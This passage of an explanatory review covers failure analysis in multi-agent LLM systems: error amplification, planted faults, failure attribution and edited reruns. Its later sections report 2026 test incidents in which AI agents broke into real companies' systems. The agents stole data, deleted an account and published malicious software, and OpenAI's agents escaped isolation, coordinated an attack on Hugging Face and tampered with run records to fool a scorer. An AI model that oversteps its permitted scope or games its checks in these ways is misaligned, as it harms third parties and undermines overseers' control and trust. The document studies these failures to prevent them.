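where $y$ is the actual success rate, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. The formula's squared errors were thus 37% smaller than those of someone who guessed the average every time, and its typical error was about 21% smaller. Most of the variation remains unexplained. With only the first four benchmarks, the figure had been 0.513.

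The formula worked better for choosing a structure. It identified the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. This is compatible with the low R-squared, because a formula can rank five structures correctly even if its performance predictions for all of them are inaccurate.

However, the researchers had fitted the formula to other models' results on the same benchmarks. When they held back a whole benchmark, the formula predicted its success rates poorly. They also tested it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid structure would do best, with 56% success. Hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with every model. The 87% is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would choose for a new model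 or a new kind of task.

### How errors could be amplified 17 times

The study reports an error amplification factor for each structure: 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams. Kim and Liu describe the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which may lead readers to conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as one agent.

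The study's own success rates rule this out. Across the first four benchmarks, single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and failed in 53.4%, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often. Independent teams failed in 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed 1.01 times as often.

Such a ratio couldn't reach 17.2 in a team of three even if errors were rare. Banu considers $n$ agents who each make an error with probability $p$, where one error is enough to spoil the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability

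$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

Dividing the team's failure rate by $p$, the failure rate of a single agent, gives a ratio of at most $n$. With three agents and a 10% error rate, the team fails in 27.1% of cases, a ratio of 2.71. If a central reviewer catches half of the errors, the team's failure rate drops to about 14.3% and the ratio to 1.43. The limit of $n$ holds even when the errors are not independent. A team could exceed it if working together made each agent more error-prone, but on these benchmarks the ceiling of 1.87 would still apply.

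The confusion comes from the study itself, whose earlier version defined the factor as the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's. The current version keeps the numbers but says they come from an analysis of the text in the traces, and it defines a separate factor for task results. A measure of text can exceed the number of agents because a wrong figure can reappear in many later messages. But such a measure describes how far errors spread in the record of a run, not how often runs fail.

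Elsewhere, the paper compares rates of factual error. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents, while the three structures in which agents communicate made 22.7% fewer on average. These figures are compatible with the large ones if errors multiply in the agents' working messages and an orchestrator or the other agents remove most of them before the team answers. Independent teams have no one to remove errors, but their agents also exchange no messages that could spread them.

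The factors also don't show how amplification varies with the task, since the study uses one constant per structure for all six benchmarks. The earlier version reported that amplification did more damage in tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect is no longer significant in the current version (p = 0.332). The finding that independent teams rank below centralised ones is more believable, because Banu's calculation also predicts it.

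*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) introduces REPA, a newer method that measures amplification more directly. The model starts from measurements of how each agent responds to an error and combines them according to the team's structure. It predicts which systems will spread errors more, and its developers have begun to use it to choose which part of a team to improve.

### Forecasts with the information held fixed

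*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that designers specify coordination separately from the agents and from the information they can access. One of its test configurations, called consensus alignment, shows what the seven parts of such a specification look like:

| Part | Consensus alignment |
|---|---|
| Agents | Three, each of which returns a probability |
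| Message routes | Every agent to every other |
| Authority | The group, with no agent able to decide alone |
| Timing | Rounds |
| Combining outputs | The value on which the agents converge |
| Stopping | When they are within 5 percentage points, or after three rounds |
| Handling failures | A failed call counts as a forecast of 50% |

The experiment compared this configuration with four others on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The others were an average of three independent forecasts, a two-round debate, an orchestrator with three specialists, and a pipeline from a researcher to an analyst to a forecaster. All five used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search, and every question was settled after the model's training data ended.

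The forecasts received a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. The score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for instance, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

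| Configuration | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Independent forecasts | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Consensus alignment | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

The agents could see the market price, which scored 0.152. A program that repeated this price would have narrowly beaten all five configurations. Without web search, the agents had little to add, so the experiment mostly tests how much each kind of coordination worsens a good forecast that is already available.

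The researchers did not fix the total amount of computation, because they regard it as a property of the structure. This makes the pipeline's small lead hard to interpret, since the pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent forecasts. Independent forecasts and consensus alignment are easier to compare, because they used nearly the same number of tokens and differ mainly in whether the agents have to agree. Requiring agreement made the score worse by 0.022. No difference between configurations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers estimate that confirming the 0.022 difference would require about 500 questions.

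They had also predicted each configuration's calibration and resolution in advance, and they count three of the five predictions as correct. That is generous, since one of the three, for debate, was only partly right. The clearest miss was the orchestrator, which they expected to be well calibrated but had the second-highest calibration error.

### When agreement makes a forecast worse

One of the three questions that produced the largest disagreements between configurations asked whether the oil price would reach $100 in April. The market put the chance at 59%, and the independent forecasts averaged 58%. The debating agents ended at 12% and the consensus group at 15%, but the price did reach $100. The researchers describe this as the suppression of a minority view. The averages alone don't show that the agents who favoured yes were a minority, but they suggest that discussion moved the group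 away from a better forecast.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that stronger models make this worse because their explanations are more persuasive. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, however, teams sometimes overturned a wrong majority.

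Another question was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. Four configurations stayed close to the market's 87%, but the agents in the consensus group started with different forecasts and converged on 35%. The stopping rule only required their forecasts to be close to one another, so they could satisfy it at any value.

The pipeline failed differently when forecasting whether the Buffalo Bills would win an American football game by more than 7.5 points. The other four configurations had no useful information and answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills won by more than 7.5 points. One game can't prove a forecast of 25% wrong, but the researchers found no real evidence behind it. The earlier stages had produced an analysis anyway, and the forecaster treated it as a reason to move away from 50%. This looks like a mismatch, because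 the forecaster relied on the analysis to contain evidence, but nothing in the pipeline required it to. A forecaster that checked for evidence itself would also have avoided the error.

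## Finding the cause of a failure: planted faults and automated attribution

A trace shows what each agent wrote before a run failed, but not what would have happened if an agent had written something else. To get evidence about that, researchers can plant a known fault in a working system and measure how often the system then fails, or they can search a failed run for the step that decided the outcome. When they plant a fault, they know the cause but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, whereas a failed run is a genuine failure whose cause they still have to find.

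### Fifteen planted faults

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) planted 15 types of fault in three teams of language-model agents. Eight types arise within a single agent: an unworkable plan, missing key information, lost memory, more text than the model can take in, an invented fact, and three mistakes in tool calls (wrong tool, wrong format, wrong value). The other seven concern what agents are told or how they communicate: unclear roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions, floods of repeated messages, message loops, and messages sent to the wrong agents.

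The researchers planted faults in three ways, without changing the systems' structure. They rewrote prompts, for example by telling one agent that it was both developer and tester. They intercepted and altered an agent's output, turning an order for a silk scarf into one for wool socks. They also replayed or redirected messages.

MetaGPT, the simulated software company, wrote short programs. Table-Critic, in which one agent checks another's answers and can send them back, answered questions about tables. Camel, a pair of agents in the roles of user and assistant, shopped on a simulated website. Each system ran with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score counts only the tasks a system solves without the fault, and is the share of those it still solves with the fault. The ranges below cover the two models.

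| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that nobody can carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Unclear roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% or 71% |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not applicable |

MetaGPT withstood the message faults because ordinary code filters out duplicates and irrelevant messages before an agent reads them. Jia and colleagues attribute its low scores elsewhere to its structure, in which each agent hands its work to the next and none sends it back. But MetaGPT and Table-Critic also did different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems on four tasks. Planted errors lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical teams,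 and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

Some of the planted contradictions are debatable. One example asks for 10% off orders over $100, with a discount of at most $5. Ten percent of such an order is always more than $10, so Jia and colleagues expect the agent to ask which rule to change. They count capping the discount at $5 as a failure, although some users would have wanted that.

The scores also depend on luck, because each task ran only once without a fault. A system may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next even with no fault planted. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) restarted successful runs of the assistant Magentic-One from intermediate steps without changing anything, and only 36.7% succeeded again. Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a planted fault, may also have lost many of those tasks by chance.

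Robustness scores also don't measure how often real systems fail, because a planted fault that makes every task fail may rarely occur in real use. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers plant communication faults partly because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

### A judge told not to check

The two models' scores for blind trust in Table-Critic differ by 64 points, and the better model has the lower score. Normally, a generator answers the question and explains its reasoning, and a judge checks the result. If the judge finds an error, other agents criticise and revise the answer. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the generator unconditionally and then planted errors in the generator's reasoning, so the judge could catch them only by disobeying its instructions.

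With GPT-5, Table-Critic still solved about 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved before (6.3%). With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved about 221 of 313 (70.6%). Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction strictly, while DeepSeek-V3 challenged suspicious reasoning in most cases.

If the judge's prompt is its specification, GPT-5 met the specification and DeepSeek-V3 violated it. The failure was then a mismatch, because the rest of Table-Critic relied on a check that the judge had been told not to make. If the judge must instead give correct verdicts whatever its prompt says, GPT-5 was the faulty component. Jia and colleagues want agents to flag instructions that conflict with other evidence. If designers required this, obedience like GPT-5's would be a component fault.

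This case also shows a weakness of the substitution test. An engineer who didn't know about the planted instruction could replace GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3, see most of the tasks recover, and conclude that GPT-5 was a poor judge. But without the fault, Table-Critic solved more of its tasks with GPT-5 (87.0%) than with DeepSeek-V3 (78.3%). The replacement would have compensated for the bad instruction without removing it.

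### The search for the decisive error

Most research on failed runs looks for the decisive error, as defined by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the failed run succeeds once step } t \text{ is corrected}\}$$

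Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems, mostly on questions that require web research or other tools. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. The definition depends on what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but the experts inferred this from the logs.

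Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. When the model read a whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It found the exact step more often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because a team has only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in the longer logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. An engineer who acted on that answer could easily repair the wrong thing.

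Newer methods give the model more structure. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model map which steps depend on which and then estimate how a correction would spread. They report up to 8.27% better step accuracy than earlier methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also improves step accuracy, though step accuracy remains far below agent accuracy.

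CoLFA (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), one of the newest methods, works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or names. A model then receives the connected steps in detail and the rest in outline, and identifies the cause in a single call. In the four main tests, CoLFA beat the most accurate rival by 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The token saving is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, because a lead of 3.26 points corresponds to six of the 184 failures in Who&When. CoLFA's lead was also statistically significant on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps.

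Both the prompts and the labels made the early results look worse. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in each log and added the annotators' guidance to the prompt, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the longer logs from 6% to 24%. They also reviewed 29 of the labels and found 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 7% of those 14 and on 53% of the other 15, so it missed almost half even when the labels were clear.

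### Editing a step and running again

Ma and colleagues deal with uncertain labels by testing each suspected mistake. Their tool, DoVer, splits a failed run into separate attempts wherever the orchestrator made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a suspected mistake and writes a correction, which may change either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. DoVer restores the system to its state just before the suspected mistake, inserts the correction, and lets the agents continue. It does this three times in all.

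With Magentic-One, 17.6% of these reruns on the Who&When questions succeeded, as did 27.5% on an easier set. With AG2, 49.0% succeeded on maths problems. DoVer counted a suspicion as validated if at least two of three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the correction but neither succeeded nor made much progress. In 99 attempts on one set of questions, it validated 16 suspicions, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, usually because the agents hadn't followed the correction.

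Some of the inconclusive attempts revealed a weakness in another layer. In one, DoVer changed the orchestrator's instruction so that it told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the answer was linked, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

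A successful rerun can still be luck, since language models rarely produce the same run twice. Huang, Narechania and Sinha measured this by restarting failed runs both with and without a repair. These are some of their results:

| System and task | Rescued with no change | Rescued with a repair |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
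| AG2, maths problems | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, research questions | 2.7% | 7.6% |

On the maths problems, most of the rescued runs would have recovered without repair, and the difference of 7.3 points could be chance. DoVer's 49.0% comes from the same kind of team on the same collection of problems, but Ma and colleagues had no unedited reruns to compare it with. The models and failures differed, so subtracting 42.1% from 49.0% wouldn't show the effect of DoVer's repairs, but much of its success there may have come from rerunning the problems. Its results with Magentic-One are more convincing, because failed runs of that system seldom recovered on their own. On multiple-choice questions, where the gains were large, some repairs may have supplied knowledge that the team lacked, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them while a different model usually ran the team.

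*ReplayRCA* (2026) builds the comparison into its score. It replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then repeats the original action at the same point and lets the agent continue another five times:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

If the new action succeeds four times and the original three times, the score is 20 percentage points, but a single run accounts for the whole difference. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim would have to remove or replace that thing and rerun the agent, or use an estimation method already checked against such reruns.

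### Two corrections, either of which works

Reruns have a limit in common with the substitution test, which is that any one of several repairs may be enough to fix the failure. In this invented trace, a user asks what 40 chairs cost in euros. Each chair costs $50 and a dollar is worth €0.90, so the right answer is €1,800.

| Step | What happens | Correction | Result after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
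| 1 | The orchestrator asks a price agent for the chair's price | Ask for the price in euros | The price agent returns 45, and the total is €1,800 |
| 2 | The price agent finds $50 and returns the number 50 | Return "50 US dollars" | The orchestrator converts the price, and the total is €1,800 |
| 3 | The orchestrator multiplies 50 by 40 and answers €2,000 | | |

Correcting either step 1 or step 2 makes the run succeed. Under the rule that the earliest mistake counts, the failure is attributed to the orchestrator at step 1. But step 1 is a mistake only if the orchestrator was supposed to name a currency. If the price agent's specification required it to return a currency with every price, step 2 was a component fault and the orchestrator's request was fine. If the specification required only a number, the price agent met it, and the failure is a mismatch unless the orchestrator was also required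 to check the currency.

*CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome, so both steps would count as responsible. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average what each correction adds across every possible order of making the corrections. In the chair example, whichever correction comes first turns the failure into a success and the other adds nothing, so each step gets half the responsibility.

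If both corrections were necessary, whichever was made first would add nothing and the other would add a full success, so each step would again get half. Shapley values are therefore the same whether either correction would be enough or both are needed. Shah tested the method on artificial data in which two steps interact, and it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the correct total of 0.91. To choose a repair, an engineer would also need to know the result of making each correction alone. When no single correction is enough, the definition used by Wang and colleagues selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

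Ma and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In one, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues judged it inappropriate to blame either agent alone. Five of their 14 uncertain labels involved similar coordination problems.

### Disagreement among experts and models

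*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark shouldn't force annotators to agree on one cause. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a good approach. For example, one may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

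MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well it reproduces the ranking. A perfect score is 1. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing 0.13; on the shorter ones, 0.79 and 0.31. Combining single answers from models of different families usually worked better than asking one model three times. A ranking gives partial credit and is an easier test than naming the exact step, so In and colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results on exact steps. GPT-5 also missed almost half of the clear labels in Ma and colleagues' review.

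Models also disagree with one another, though how much depends on the traces. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, two of the three agreed on 346, and the other 384 went to manual review. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement on 57 runs of a coding agent. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 chose the same step in 21 runs, and a GPT-6 model agreed with both in only three. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other in 52 runs, but they may make the same errors because they are closely related.

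Shen and colleagues also tested the labels by experiment. They restarted the coding agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. If 60% of restarts from just before a step succeed and 20% of restarts from just after it do, that step lowered the chance of success by 40 percentage points. At 66% of the steps that the four main judges had labelled, the measured chance of success did not fall.

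That result doesn't prove all those labels wrong, because the measure compares a step with what this agent usually does at that point. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in nine of ten runs and succeeds only in the run without it. Its chance of success is 10% before the step and zero after the mistake, and 16 restarts on either side of a labelled step could easily fail to show a drop that small. Correcting the mistake would still rescue the run, so the mistake would be a decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

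The agent's own chance of success is more useful than a judge's label for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting where their measurements indicated would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the point a judge labelled brought no such gain. However, measuring one failed run took 331 continuations on average, and few developers could run that many for every failure.

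## The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which agents reached real systems

Editing a run and restarting it can also help explain real accidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July and attributed them mainly to the test set-up. In September, after many edited reruns, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth and put more of the blame on the models.

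### What the models knew and what their supervisors knew

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it tested them without the misuse safeguards it adds to released models.

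In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. The network was connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this.

The supervisors could have learned of the incidents from the transcripts. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began to search for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic made contact with had not noticed anything either.

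The models had more evidence than their supervisors, because they came across real websites and real data. They interpreted it in different ways:

| Model | Situation in the exercise | How the model interpreted the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | Part of the exercise | Changed a system's settings and read one person's personal information |
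| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but included in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software registry | A simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
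| Internal research model | Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Entered one company's system, then stopped |

### Contradictory information about the network

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so the models arguably had reason to treat the systems they found as simulated. On this view, the incidents happened because the network was open although the prompt described it as closed.

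The failure sounds like a mismatch between layers, but it could also be a component fault. If Irregular had agreed to supply a sealed network, the network was the faulty component because it did not meet its specification. If Irregular believed that internet access was allowed, each company may have done its part as it understood it, and the failure was a mismatch. Anthropic calls the cause both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but doesn't say what requirements the two companies had agreed on.

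The incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 included a clearer component fault. When the model realised that it had made its task impossible, it tried to give up with the command meant for that, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times before the session ended.

### The case against the models

In September, Anthropic named biased reasoning and recklessness as problems with the models' behaviour. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on. Recklessness means being willing to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned because of what the models were willing to do to reach the goal it had set, although none of them pursued a goal of its own.

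It was most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It took that date as a sign that someone had staged them.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions. This gap probably overstates the bias, since the copies had to answer a direct question and had not seen the earlier context, including the false statement about the internet.

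### Changing the evidence, the instructions and the model

The edited reruns are stronger evidence, because they compare the same model at the same point with and without a change.

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that the network was real | Mythos 5 | It mentioned this possibility in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
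| A reminder to stay within the task's named targets | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with none without the reminder |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | It interacted with the system in 23% of reruns instead of 69%, and mostly only read data |
| Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Research model | It gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone |

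The last three changes altered only what the model was told it could do, and each prevented most or all of the harmful behaviour. This supports the view that the models and the test set-up were mismatched. The last result also suggests that a working command for giving up might have prevented the incident with the early Opus 4.6. However, Mythos 5 needed an unmistakable statement before it took the risk to real people seriously, and a more careful model would have stopped sooner.

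The reruns also weakened one of Anthropic's July conclusions. The company had been somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest at the time, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been due to chance.

Anthropic also changed the model and kept the situation the same. It restarted three of the runs just before a harmful step and let newer models take the next turn. These are the approximate shares of reruns in which the model did not go ahead:

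| Run | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 was completely careful in one run and not at all careful in another, so a model's behavior in one test does not reliably predict its behavior in the next. Each model also took only one turn, in a run that another model had begun, and may not behave the same way when it runs from the start.

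Correct isolation would have prevented all four incidents, because the models would have had no route to outside systems. Clearer instructions or a more careful model might have prevented them too, so the substitution test again does not identify a single cause.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its actions included pressing a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An accidental internet connection can't explain that behaviour, so at least for Mythos 5, the model was part of the problem.

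Whether that makes Mythos 5 a faulty component depends on the specification. The prompts in Anthropic's own tests set no limits on where to search, and the model searched for the flag as instructed. But Anthropic also expects Claude to behave appropriately when other layers fail, and Mythos 5 did not meet that requirement.

A training decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on some tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. This version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

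Newer models behave better in simulated versions of the incidents. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. However, whenever the newer models caused harm, they had concluded, this time correctly, that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

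### No concealment, and the repairs

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in the four incidents, and no coordination between agents. The models' explanations may still have been incomplete. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 run with questions, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of the answers it believed were private and 13% of the others.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now requires outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run live so that they can end it if the model leaves the permitted area. Anthropic also added its own monitors, which block suspicious actions before they take effect and alert a person. These monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests on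 the old transcripts. A different monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Another new rule changes what testers tell the model. They should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence was false if the network was open, and it did not forbid the model to use the connection. The new one still applies if the network is misconfigured.

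A reminder may not be enough on its own in a long run. The reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns worked in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The original run had almost 1,900 actions.

### OpenAI's agents organise themselves

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Hundreds of agents worked together in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research.

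OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of these seem to have been trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

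The agents communicated through a service that they all used to install software. As METR understands it, the service was not explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another. It could therefore work as designed and still not provide the isolation that OpenAI's tests relied on, so this part of the incident was a mismatch between layers.

An earlier repair had left that mismatch in place. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a vulnerability in the service and switched to a new copy of it. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several other signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

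The agents also created their own coordination layer. They handed out assignments, named owners for shared files and gave one another a chance to veto risky steps. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The rules didn't always work. Another agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. OpenAI had not designed this layer, so a review of its intended architecture would not have found it.

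The mismatch does not excuse the agents, because OpenAI had clearly told them to use only the specified weakness. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they very rarely stopped. Unlike the models in Anthropic's incidents, some also tampered with the records of their own runs. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and warns that it may have missed errors in the analysis.

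The benchmark also contributed. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Many worked hard to fool a check they had read about in a paper on ExploitGym, although OpenAI's tests didn't include that check.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). An experiment by Anthropic supports the conclusion about alignment. In a simplified simulation of the incident, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. All nine models faced the same situation, so the difference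 came from the models. However, the simulation placed only one live agent among notes left by others, so it doesn't show how the ordinary models would have behaved in a group of hundreds.

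## The CASE framework and its 62 incidents coded by layer

The break-in at Hugging Face involved single agents, a self-organised crowd of agents, and supervisors who missed the warnings. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that companies face a different problem at each of these scales, and that an older science exists for each. CASE stands for Control theory, complex Adaptive systems, Supervisory cybernetics and Engineering operations.

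| CASE layer | Science | What the layer takes from it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Control theory | The task is the target, monitoring measures the deviation, and guardrails correct it | Gradual drift from the task |
| Group of agents | Complex systems theory | Limits on how errors spread | Cascades |
| People and agents | Cybernetics, the study of regulation | Enough supervisory capacity for whatever the agents may do | Oversight in name only |
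| Whole fleet | Reliability engineering | A budget of tolerable errors | Unnoticed decline, runaway costs |

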